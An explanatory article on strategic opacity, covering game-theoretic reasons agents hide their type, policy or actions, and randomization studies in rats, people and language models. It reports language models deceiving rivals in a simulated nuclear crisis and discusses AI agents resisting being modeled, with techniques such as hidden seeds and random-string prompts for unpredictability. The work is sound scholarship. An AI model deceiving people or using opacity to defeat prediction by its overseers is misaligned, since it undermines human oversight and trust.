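# Strategic opacity and the incentive for AI agents to resist being modeled

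## What it means to be modeled, and why it can help or hurt

Strategic opacity means deliberately keeping others from learning one's aims, how one makes decisions or what one will do next, because being known would be a disadvantage. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. Game theorists call these parties agents, which can be people, states, firms or computer programs. Whenever one agent gains an advantage by predicting another, the other has a reason to become harder to predict.

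A program's behaviour follows from its source code. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that another party can therefore sometimes predict it reliably, by reading the code or by running a copy in a simulated environment, which nobody can do with a human rival. They call this simulation. Better prediction could do a great deal of good, since on one leading account of war, rational parties sometimes fight because neither can find out how strong or determined the other is. But it could also lead agents to make themselves harder to predict, which would restore that uncertainty.

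### Type, policy and realized action

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes in part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction of another agent's next action, its class of behaviour ("defensive" or "aggressive", say), or its goals and plans. The agent that makes the prediction to choose its own action is the modeler, and the agent it predicts is the modeled agent. Fictitious play, one of the earliest modeling procedures, dates from 1951. Each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy.

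A modeler can learn three things about an agent: its type, its policy and its realized action. The type is the set of facts that determine the agent's payoffs, such as its values, costs and strength. The policy is the rule that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. The realized action is what the policy produces on a given occasion. If a woman is selling a car, for example, her type includes the lowest price she would accept. Her policy might be to refuse any first offer and toss a coin to decide whether to accept the second. Her realized action is the answer she gives the buyer this afternoon.

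Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others. A buyer who knows the seller's lowest price can work out her policy only if he assumes that she bargains sensibly, and Albrecht and Stone note that real players often don't play ideally. A buyer who knows her policy still can't tell how the coin will land. A single refusal is consistent with many policies and many lowest prices.

The difference between an agent's policy and the action it actually takes matters most when the agent uses a mixed strategy, meaning that it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability one third. Knowing this policy gives a modeler no advantage, because she learns only the odds. If she can also predict the robot's random number generator, she knows each move in advance and can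 win every time.

Current language models can partly reconstruct a policy from observed actions. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) hid the code of 75 game-playing programs, fifteen in each of five games. Twelve language models watched the programs play against various opponents, and could also write their own opponents to provoke revealing moves. Each model then submitted a program meant to act as the hidden one would. Measured move by move, the best model closed 72 percent of the gap between a simple default program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34 percent. Models wrote measurably better counter-strategies against a target when given their own reconstruction of it, and weaker models gained most. Stronger programs were barely harder to reconstruct (the correlation between strength and difficulty was only 0.10), although all the targets came from the top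 of their pools. The task was easier in one respect than modeling an adaptive agent, because every target was a fixed program that could not change its policy once someone began to study it.

### What counts as strategic opacity

An agent can hide any of the three. The car seller who keeps her lowest price to herself hides her type. A bank that keeps its credit-scoring formula secret hides its policy, and a poker player who secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff hides the realized action. The hiding is strategic because each of them expects that someone else would use the knowledge against them.

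*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes deception as taking actions designed to mislead others. An agent can be opaque without deceiving anyone, as when a bank declines to publish its formula. A liar wants the other side to hold a particular false belief, whereas an opaque agent is content if the other side has no belief firm enough to act on.

Lying and opacity overlap in practice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an experiment in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model forecast its rival's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. A model that signalled restraint and then escalated had lied. But a rival that sees many such mismatches can no longer draw any conclusions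 from the signals, so repeated lying produces opacity. One model reviewed an opponent's record of mismatched signals, attributed it to either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and decided to assume deception.

Poor impulse control would have been accidental noise, which strategic opacity also excludes. Payne built noise into the game by giving the program a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that model could tell that the action was an accident, and its opponent had to guess at the intent. A mistake and a deliberate gamble can therefore look identical from outside, but an agent that randomizes on purpose picks the probabilities that serve it best against a modeler. The probabilities of mistakes depend on the agent's defects, and may well leave it both unpredictable and worse off.

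Some agents may value privacy for its own sake. In *The Value of Privacy*, van Otterloo analyses games in which an agent's payoff depends partly on the outcome and partly on how much information its strategy gives away. Such an agent will accept a worse outcome to reveal less, even if nobody could exploit what it reveals. An agent that practises strategic opacity would not do this, because it hides information only when others could profit from it.

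Engineers who study control systems use "opacity" more narrowly. They call a system opaque if an outside observer cannot be certain, from what they observe, whether some secret event has occurred. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how uncertain the observer remains about the secret. The observer in that paper knows the agent's policy completely. An agent can therefore publish its full decision rule and still conceal particular facts about itself, provided that the rule makes the same observable behaviour likely whether or not the secret holds. The method also requires the agent to keep its overall performance above a set level, because concealment can reduce performance.

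Modeling an opponent and hiding from it are separate sources of advantage. In *InfoChess* (2026), a chess-like game about inferring where the opponent's king is, programs that chose moves to learn more about that king raised their own scores. Programs that modeled what the opponent could see and moved their own king out of view lowered the opponent's score. A program that did both raised its own score and lowered its opponent's.

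### When being predictable hurts, and when it pays

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which a predictable player loses. Two players, a modeler and the agent it models, each lay down a coin at the same moment. The modeler wins a penny from the modeled agent if the faces match and loses a penny to it if they differ. An agent's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what it expects the other to do. If the modeled agent always plays heads, the modeler's best response is heads, and the modeled agent loses every round. Alternating between heads and tails is no better once the modeler has noticed the pattern.

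Suppose instead that the modeled agent plays heads with probability p, and that the modeler knows p but not how any given toss will fall. If the modeler plays heads, its average gain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies per round. If it plays tails, its average gain is 1 − 2p. The modeler picks whichever is positive, so an agent that plays heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round, or about 20 pennies over a hundred rounds. At p = 0.5 both gains are zero, so the modeled agent breaks even on average, although the modeler knows its policy perfectly.

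If both players choose 50:50, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a set of strategies an equilibrium. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in this game, since one player always loses and would have won by playing the other face. The archived wiki article *Matching pennies* states that only the equilibrium strategy is safe from exploitation, and that anyone who faces it has an expected payoff of exactly zero.

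Tossing a fair coin protects a player against a modeler who knows the policy, but not against one who can foresee each toss, as with the rock-paper-scissors robot. It also gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays heads, the coin-tosser breaks even on average, while a player who modeled that person would win every round.

In other situations, being predictable earns the other side's cooperation. A lender who would otherwise turn a borrower away will lend if she can see in advance that he will repay, so he wants her to model him. His policy amounts to a commitment if she can see it before she decides and he cannot change it afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues observe that an agent's owner can raise or lower the cost of simulation. An owner whose interests clash entirely with the modeler's may withhold details or obfuscate the design, while one who needs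 the modeler's trust may make the agent easier to understand or even pay part of the cost of the analysis.

An agent may not know whether hiding will help it, and hiding can backfire even against people who are trying to cheat. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies rules such as credit scoring, where applicants alter their features in order to pass. Applicants try to learn a bank's rule even when it is secret, and a rule designed to withstand people who know it may misjudge people who are guessing at it. The paper defines the price of opacity as the difference in prediction error between a secret and a published rule, and gives a condition under which that price is strictly positive, so that the bank would do better to publish.

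### Private information and costly conflict

In matching pennies, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In most disputes, though, the two sides also have some interests in common, and Fearon (1995) starts from that fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys value, so two states that are going to fight would both be better off if they could agree beforehand to the outcome they expect and avoid the destruction. Fearon therefore asks why rational leaders ever fight.

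Fearon's model represents the dispute as a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Fighting is therefore worth p − c<sub>A</sub> on average to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. A will accept any share of the prize above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B will concede to A any share below p + c<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range between these limits has width c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of fighting. As long as war costs anything, some peaceful division is better for both sides. In Fearon's example, two parties dispute $100, each would win a war half the time, and war costs each $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than war. The result requires that the prize can be divided and that neither side is risk-seeking, assumptions that Fearon considers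 mild.

If both sides know all the numbers, they settle. An example with different numbers shows how a settlement can fail when one side doesn't. A and B dispute 100, and fighting costs each side 10. A is either weak, with a 0.6 probability of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.8 probability. Only A knows which. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

A weak A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war and accepts no less than that. A strong A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and accepts no less than 70. Against a strong A, B wins only one time in five, so war is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. Only two offers make sense for B, 50 and 70. An offer between them gives up more than 50 without satisfying a strong A, an offer above 70 gives up more than either type requires, and an offer below 50 leads to war with either type. Let q be the probability B assigns to A being strong.

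| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A accepts, B keeps 50 | A fights, B expects 10 | 50 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 50 − 40q |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

The low offer is better for B when 50 − 40q is more than 30, that is, when q is below one half. If B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is strong, offering 50 yields 38 on average and offering 70 yields only 30. So B offers 50, and 30 percent of the time the result is war. The war wastes 20, so a split of 80 to A and 20 to B would have left each of them 10 better off than fighting did. B's offer was still the right choice given its beliefs, because the likely gain from a better bargain outweighed the risk of war.

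A strong A cannot solve this problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would make the same announcement to raise the offer it receives from 50 to 70. B knows this and ignores the announcement. Fearon proves more generally that statements a side can make without giving anything up do not change the risk of war, though he sets aside cases in which the side making the demand chooses at random. The explanation requires both private information, which one side has about itself and the other lacks, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the two sides could learn the information by asking each other.

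Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russian officials told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have said so whether or not it intended to fight. The German foreign secretary had written days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its words more believable by taking steps that a less determined state would hesitate to take, such as mobilizing troops, but those steps carry their own risk of war.

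States sometimes have reason to look weaker than they are, or to reveal nothing. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought their army was almost certain to beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recent reforms. If Russian leaders had agreed with that estimate, they might have conceded more, and most historians think Japan would have compromised. But armies rarely publish what they know or plan, because an enemy can use that information to fight better.

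*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) turns this last point into a separate theory. In the usual model, a strong side would prove its strength if it could, so staying silent would reveal weakness. At Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, the Union commander John Wilder refused to surrender because he had no reason to believe the enemy's claims of overwhelming force. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder gave up without a further battle. Lindsey adds a choice of battle plan to the model. The defender wants to match the attacker's plan and the attacker wants to avoid a match, much as in the game of matching pennies. Showing strength may now help the enemy pick the right defence. Under some conditions, both strong and weak sides prefer to keep quiet and fight, even when honest proof is available and free.

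In the numerical example, a B that could model A well enough to see its type would offer 70 to a strong A and 50 to a weak one, and there would never be a war. (Fearon's other main explanation for war, that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain, would remain, since states may face that problem even when nothing is hidden.) With q at 30 percent, B's average payoff would rise from 38 to 44. A's would stay the same, because a strong A gets 70 whether it fights or settles, and a weak A gets 50 whether or not B can see its type. If q is above one half, a B that can't see A's type offers 70 to everyone, so a weak A loses 20 when B can see its type.

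This lopsided result arises because only B makes an offer. If the two sides split the savings from peace evenly, a strong A that B recognized as strong would get 80 instead of the 70 it expects from war, so it would want B to model it. A weak A would still rather be mistaken for a strong one. Whether an agent wants to be modeled therefore depends on its type and on how the parties divide the savings.

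Hammond and colleagues point out that bargaining failures of this sort come from the parties' incentives rather than from a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not fix them by default. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that agents which expect a system to predict them may adapt to the prediction, so modeling becomes part of the strategic interaction. A modeled agent might guard its type more closely or create new uncertainty about itself. Even if modeling removes the private information that leads to costly conflict, these responses could restore it.

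## Randomizing so that actions cannot be predicted

The simplest way to be unpredictable is to choose actions at random. A fair coin is enough in matching pennies, because heads and tails are worth the same. When some actions are worth more than others, an agent has to work out the right odds and then follow them without leaving a pattern.

### Odds that are safe to publish

Suppose a guard can watch one of two buildings each night, a vault holding goods worth 3 or a shop holding goods worth 1. A thief chooses one building to rob. He gets nothing if the guard is there and takes everything if she isn't. The thief wants to maximize the average loss, and the guard wants to minimize it.

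If the guard always watches the vault, the thief robs the shop and the loss is 1 a night. If she always watches the shop, he robs the vault and the loss is 3. Suppose instead that she watches the vault with probability p, and the thief knows p. Robbing the vault then brings him 3(1 − p) on average, and robbing the shop brings him p. He will pick whichever is larger, so she wants to make the larger one as small as possible. As p rises, his gain from the vault falls and his gain from the shop grows, so her best choice is where they are equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 0.75. The thief then averages 0.75 a night whichever building he robs, which is less than he could get from a guard with a fixed post, even though he knows her policy.

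The thief can protect himself in the same way. If he robs the vault with probability a, the average loss is 1 − a when the guard watches the vault and 3a when she watches the shop. These are equal when a = 0.25, which again gives an average loss of 0.75. So even if each knows the other's odds, the guard can keep her average loss to at most 0.75, and the thief can guarantee himself an average gain of at least 0.75.

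John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always coincide in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite number of actions, provided the players can randomize. This is called the minimax theorem because the guard minimizes the maximum that the thief can take. A player who randomizes with the right probabilities does no worse when the opponent knows their policy. If the players had to use fixed actions, a guard who had to announce a post would lose 1, and a thief who had to announce a target would get nothing.

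The guarantee holds only on average. If the guard and the thief both play these odds, the thief finds the vault unguarded on one night in sixteen and takes 3. If the guard's employer could not survive that loss, the guard would have to value the vault at more than 3 and would watch it more often.

### The draw has to stay hidden

The thief in this example knows the odds but not where the guard will be tonight. Suppose he can also find out where she will be, perhaps because she draws lots in the afternoon and writes the result in a diary he can read. On the 75 percent of nights when she watches the vault, he robs the shop and takes 1. On the other nights he empties the vault and takes 3. The average loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, so she would do better to watch the vault every night and lose 1.

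| Chance that the guard watches the vault | Average loss if the thief knows only the odds | Average loss if he foresees each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The thief may see the diary only on some days. If he foresees a fraction f of the draws and knows only the odds on the remaining nights, the 75 percent policy costs 1.5f + 0.75(1 − f), or 0.75 + 0.75f. That is less than 1 as long as f is below one third. If more draws than that leak out, the guard should stop randomizing and stay at the vault. (Matching pennies offers no such fallback.)

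Randomizing works only if the agent has a source of randomness that the modeler can't see. This is a problem for software, because most programs get their random numbers by applying fixed arithmetic to a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Anyone who copies the program and its seed can compute its draws in advance. Language models have a similar weakness. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a model's output as a function of the prompt, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its likeliest next word. A modeler who has the same model and knows all three can compute the output exactly.

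An agent's owner can prevent this by storing the seed separately from the program, or by having the agent draw fresh numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, when it acts. A copy made earlier then reveals the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. Numbers that only look random don't protect the agent. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, point out that the usual compression tests can't detect that an algorithm produced a sequence such as the digits of π. Misaki and Akiba had a model write strings of characters at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely next word. The strings became more complex, and so harder to compress, as the model reasoned for longer. But a modeler who ran the same model on the same prompt should get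 the same strings.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

When one side's gain is the other's loss, a player neither gains nor loses by publishing the odds. In other games, publishing them can help. Suppose the thief can sell the contents of either building for the same price, while the guard's employer still loses 3 or 1, depending on which one is robbed. The thief now cares only about his chance of finding a building unguarded, which is 1 − p for the vault and p for the shop.

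If the two choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has the guard watching each building half the time. If she watched the vault more often, the thief would rob the shop, so she would want to watch the shop, and he would then prefer the vault. Her own losses affect how often the thief robs each building, but not how often she watches each one, which depends only on what keeps him indifferent between them. He robs the vault a quarter of the time, and the average loss is 0.75.

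Now suppose the guard can commit to a policy before the thief chooses, and she announces that she will watch the vault 51 percent of the time. The shop is then slightly more likely than the vault to be unguarded, so the thief always goes there, and the average loss falls to 0.51. If she had committed to watching the vault every night, the loss would have been 1. With the 51 percent policy, she draws the thief to the less valuable building and still stops him almost half the time.

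Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy (the leader) does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once, provided that the other player (the follower) breaks ties in the leader's favour. The guard arranged this by choosing 51 percent instead of 50. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best odds to commit to. For each action the follower might take, a computer finds the leader's best odds among those that would make the follower choose it. The leader then picks the best of these solutions. The calculation is quick even for large games if the leader knows the follower's payoffs, but it can become intractable when the follower might be any of several types.

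This sort of commitment is hard to show to the thief, because he sees where the guard goes each night but not the odds she uses. He would need thousands of nights of observation to tell 51 percent from 49. If he has to infer the odds, the guard should therefore choose odds further from even, say 60 percent, and accept an average loss of 0.6. She will also be tempted to wait at the shop once she knows that the thief always goes there, and the commitment fails if he expects her to give in.

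Los Angeles International Airport put the idea into practice in 2007. Researchers at the University of Southern California built a program called ARMOR that schedules police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols with dogs in its terminals. The program assumes that attackers watch the airport before they strike and may learn how likely each target is to be guarded. It calculates the best odds under that assumption, giving more coverage to targets whose loss would be worse, and then draws each schedule at random. This avoids the habits that human schedulers tend to fall into, which a patient observer can learn. But attacks on airports are so rare that counting them can't show whether the schedules deter anyone.

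### Where randomizing is useless or harmful

Randomizing helps an agent only against someone who would use a prediction to harm it. Without such an opponent, the agent can't gain from randomizing, because the average payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its actions and so can't exceed the best of them. Suppose food appears each day on the left with probability 70 percent and otherwise on the right. An animal that always goes left eats on 70 percent of days, while one that goes left at random 70 percent of the time eats on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. People in experiments often behave like the second animal, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

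Randomizing does harm in coordination problems, where both sides want their actions to fit together. If two people meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to a random side, they will block each other half the time. If both are known to keep right, they never block each other. Random stepping is still an equilibrium, since neither person can do better by changing alone, but it is a bad one for both.

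Some agents have to coordinate with partners while hiding their plans from an opponent. Suppose two guards protect three equally valuable buildings, and each can watch one building a night. If each guard chooses at random without consulting the other, they pick the same building a third of the time, and any given building is unguarded on four nights in nine. If they share a secret random draw that the thief can't predict and use it to go to different buildings, any given building is unguarded on one night in three.

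### Rats and mice against a computer that predicts them

Whether animals can randomize is not obvious, since brains generally use past experience to choose better actions. *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014) tested this by making rats play against a computer. On each trial, a rat poked its nose into a left or right hole. The computer predicted the choice from the rat's earlier behaviour, and the rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong. A rat that chose at random with equal odds would be rewarded half the time, however good the program was.

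The rats faced three programs of increasing strength. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (Wang, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) later used the weakest one with mice and explains how it works. The program checks what the animal did after each recent sequence of choices, and after each recent sequence of choices and rewards, going back up to four trials. If the animal chose "left" significantly more or less than half the time after any of these histories, the program uses the strongest such bias to predict the next choice. Otherwise, it picks a side at random. The intermediate program for the rats searched for the same biases but acted on them however small they were. The strongest used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one good prediction.

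Twelve or thirteen rats played each program. In their first session against the weakest program, the rats earned rewards on 41.6 percent of trials. When Tervo and colleagues replayed those choices against the stronger programs, the reward rate would have fallen to 34.4 percent against the intermediate one and 30.6 percent against the strongest. But rats that played the stronger programs themselves did about as well as those facing the weakest, because their choices had fewer patterns. Some rats eventually reached reward rates as high as 60 percent against the weakest program, which random choice could not explain. They had apparently learned enough about how it predicted their choices to outguess it.

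To test whether rats facing the strongest program had stopped using experience, the experimenters secretly changed the task. The sequence left-left-right, or for some rats its mirror image, now always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it perfectly would be rewarded on 33 percent of trials, and a rat choosing at random on about 16 percent. Eight rats that had been playing the intermediate program reached 23.75 percent by the third session, matching rats with long training on the task. Sixteen rats that had been playing the strongest program reached only 14.5 percent. At the start, they had produced the winning sequence by chance about as often as the other group, but they did not learn from it, so the randomness that had protected them against the computer now made them miss easy rewards.

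The experimenters also switched off the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that seems to hold an animal's model of its surroundings. Rats playing the intermediate program then behaved more randomly and earned more, 47.6 percent instead of 44.5, because their attempts to outguess the computer had been making them easier to predict. Switching off the region made no measurable difference to rats playing the strongest program, presumably because they had already stopped relying on it. Reducing the region's supply of noradrenaline, a signalling chemical, allowed rats that had faced the strongest program to learn the hidden sequence again.

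Against the strongest program, the rats averaged about 48 percent, slightly but significantly below the 50 percent that perfectly random choices would achieve. Tervo and colleagues could not say whether a small bias towards one side or an imperfect source of randomness in the brain caused the shortfall. They also note that no experiment can prove a process truly random. Zenil and colleagues analysed rats' play against computer competitors using a different measure, which estimates how much computation it takes to produce a sequence from its shortest description. They found that the complexity of the rats' choices eventually matched that of the competitor.

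A good score does not by itself show that an animal is randomizing. The five mice that Wang and colleagues trained got close to the best possible reward rate, but their behaviour fit well with a model that combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The program they played against ignored any bias too small to be statistically significant, so their choices could be somewhat regular without losing them reward. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues tracked mice as they learned a similar game and moved from predictable patterns to nearly optimal random play. Signals of the latest reward remained strong across the surface of the mice's brains, but they no longer predicted the next choice.

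### People and professional athletes

People also switch between modeling an opponent and choosing at random. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, Kikumoto and Mayr (2019) ran five experiments with a version of matching pennies in which one player is a fox and the other a rabbit. On each trial, both choose between two rules, "freeze" and "run". The fox wins if the choices match, and the rabbit if they differ.

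Most of the opponents were simulated. Each switched rules from one trial to the next at a fixed rate, between about 20 and 80 percent, and otherwise chose at random. A player who notices this rate can exploit it. Against a rabbit that switches 80 percent of the time, a fox that has just won should switch too, because the rabbit will probably move, while a fox that has just lost should stay, because the rabbit will probably come to it.

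After a win, players followed this logic fairly well, switching more often against opponents who switched more often. After a loss, they switched about half the time, almost regardless of the opponent. In the second experiment, Kikumoto and Mayr lengthened the pause between trials from 0.3 seconds to one second. This made no difference, so the randomness was not just a brief shock from losing. In the third experiment, which had simpler rules, players modeled their opponents better after both wins and losses, but they still did so better after wins. Scalp recordings of electrical activity fitted this account. After wins, activity over the middle of the front of the brain reflected the opponent's strategy and predicted the player's next choice. After losses, there was almost no such activity.

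The simulated opponents never reacted to what these players did, so the players had no modeler to defend against. A fox that always modeled the 80 percent switcher would win 80 percent of trials, and one that chose at random would win half. Across the experiments, players who modeled their opponents more closely won more. The turn to randomness after a loss looks more like a general habit than a calculated defence, though the habit may be sensible in ordinary life, where losing can mean that an opponent has worked out what one is doing. When people played one another in real time, Kikumoto and Mayr found a similar but much weaker pattern. They measured how closely players followed their opponent's switching, on a scale where 1 means that the two rates match. The average was 0.16 with human opponents and at least 0.61 with simulated ones, but human opponents varied less, so there was less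 to learn.

Professional athletes come closer to the theory. A tennis player who serves to the receiver's left and right with the equilibrium odds should win the same share of points on both sides, since otherwise he would gain by using the better side more often. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this on professional matches in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) and found win rates consistent with it, though the players switched sides too often for truly random play. Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that studies of penalty kicks in football also find play close to equilibrium. In laboratory games, the average over many people often comes close to the equilibrium odds while individuals do not, so an opponent who faces one person at a time can still exploit that person's habits.

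### Language models know the odds but do not follow them

Language models can fail to randomize when asked, even though they produce text by drawing each word from a set of probabilities. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request a hundred times in separate calls. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in two of the hundred calls. At 49 percent the models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50 percent they switched to "1". Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect.

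Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked for the cause. Most of their tests used GPT-4o, an older model. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in about half of them. Yet it could describe a set of probabilities accurately. On a scale from 0, a perfect match with the requested probabilities, to 1, its average error was 0.03 when it described them in a single reply and 0.52 when it had to draw from them one answer at a time.

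The problem gets worse during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family of models, the error rose from 0.236 before post-training to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive stages. In another family, further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. By the time a model answers, it may favour one option so heavily that raising the temperature can't correct it. For one target, Jang and colleagues estimate that restoring odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider allows no more than 2.

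In games, an agent must also choose the right odds. Yang and Zhang gave five models a version of matching pennies in which matching on heads pays more than matching on tails. The models could work out the correct mix of heads and tails but did not play it. When the researchers described a similar game as a contest between a start-up and a large competitor, the models were less likely to look for a mix. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that its rival would block the most profitable product, so it chose the other one. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would have beaten it.

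Ordinary rock-paper-scissors can't separate choosing the odds from following them, because its equilibrium is the same as picking blindly among the three moves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) therefore changes the payoffs so that the equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Foster went further and tested the two abilities in separate tasks. He used six current models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. (Haiku, Luna and Flash are not their makers' strongest models, which might do better.)

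In Foster's game, a row player who wants to match chooses top or bottom, and a column player who wants to mismatch chooses left or right. Foster varied the row player's prize for top and left but kept the column player's prizes the same. As with the guard's losses, a player's own prize should not affect how often that player chooses each option, so the row player should choose top half the time however large the prize is. The column player should choose left less often as the prize grows.

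When the prize was largest, at eight times the base amount, and Foster let the models reason first, they chose top, the action that could win it, in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of people did the same. A column player who expects this will always choose right, and the row player then earns the base amount every time, compared with an average of 1.875 times the base amount in equilibrium. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning, including sixteen replies from Gemma 4. In all sixteen, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action.

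Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number. When he told them what probabilities to use, the tool cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, though, they had to decide for themselves whether to use it. Haiku used it almost every time and Luna usually did, but Gemma 4 used it in only 7 percent of decisions once the prize was large, when the temptation to play top was strongest. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's choices and playing its best response against the other half. The opponent made no clear gain against Haiku and Luna, but earned about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against the other four models.

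Showing a model its own earlier choices is a poor substitute for giving it a random number. Foster had the models make ten consecutive choices at even odds while they could see their earlier ones. Five of the six models switched options 80 to 99 percent of the time, showing the same habit as the tennis players but much more strongly. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences, so an opponent who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth every time.

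### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba offer a method that needs no outside tool. Their prompt, String Seed of Thought, tells a model to write a random string of characters and then use it to pick an action. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options, and use the remainder to choose. Suppose a model playing rock-paper-scissors writes "kQ7". The codes are 107, 81 and 55, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so the model plays the move it has assigned to 0.

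The method works even though models don't write perfectly random strings, because the sum of many character codes is less biased than each code alone. Suppose there are two options, each character has an odd code with probability 0.7, and the characters are independent. The chance that the sum of n codes is odd then differs from one half by 0.5 × 0.4<sup>n</sup>. With one character the difference is 20 percentage points, and with five it is about half a percentage point. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result. They also show that hashing, another way of converting the string, works when each character depends to some extent on the ones before it.

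They tested the prompt on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. With it, DeepSeek-R1 reproduced odds of 30 to 70 about as accurately as an ordinary random number generator. The prompt reduced the error in every test but one, a fair coin toss by a model that was already close to even. They also had a language model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns. The programs had access to every earlier move by both sides, but the language model did not. When left to choose freely, the model lost consistently, and when told to choose randomly, it did better but still lost. With the string prompt, its average score was close to zero, the expected score that the minimax theorem guarantees for a player who randomizes correctly.

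Those programs had access only to past moves. An opponent with a copy of the model, its prompt and its seed could generate the same string and know the move in advance, so a model using the prompt still needs a hidden source of randomness. The model must also be able to do the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to carry it out. A model that uses only the first character of its string keeps whatever bias that character has.

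It is sometimes better not to randomize. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five models in a game whose equilibrium is to pick among all the options with equal odds. The weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. The stronger ones could be persuaded to randomize, especially when the prompt explained that doing so was the equilibrium. When they faced a weaker opponent, however, they stopped randomizing and exploited its patterns. Playing this way makes a model predictable again if the opponent adapts.

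Predictable play is a bigger problem for language models than for people, because many users rely on the same model. Foster points out that an opponent who learns one copy's habits may be able to exploit the same habits in other copies with similar prompts. When the right odds for each action are known, he suggests giving the model those odds and a random number generator.

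## How unpredictability can make a threat credible

Randomizing protects an agent from an opponent who would predict its next move and exploit it. Unpredictability can also help an agent make threats, because people may believe a threat from an erratic agent that they would dismiss from a sensible one.

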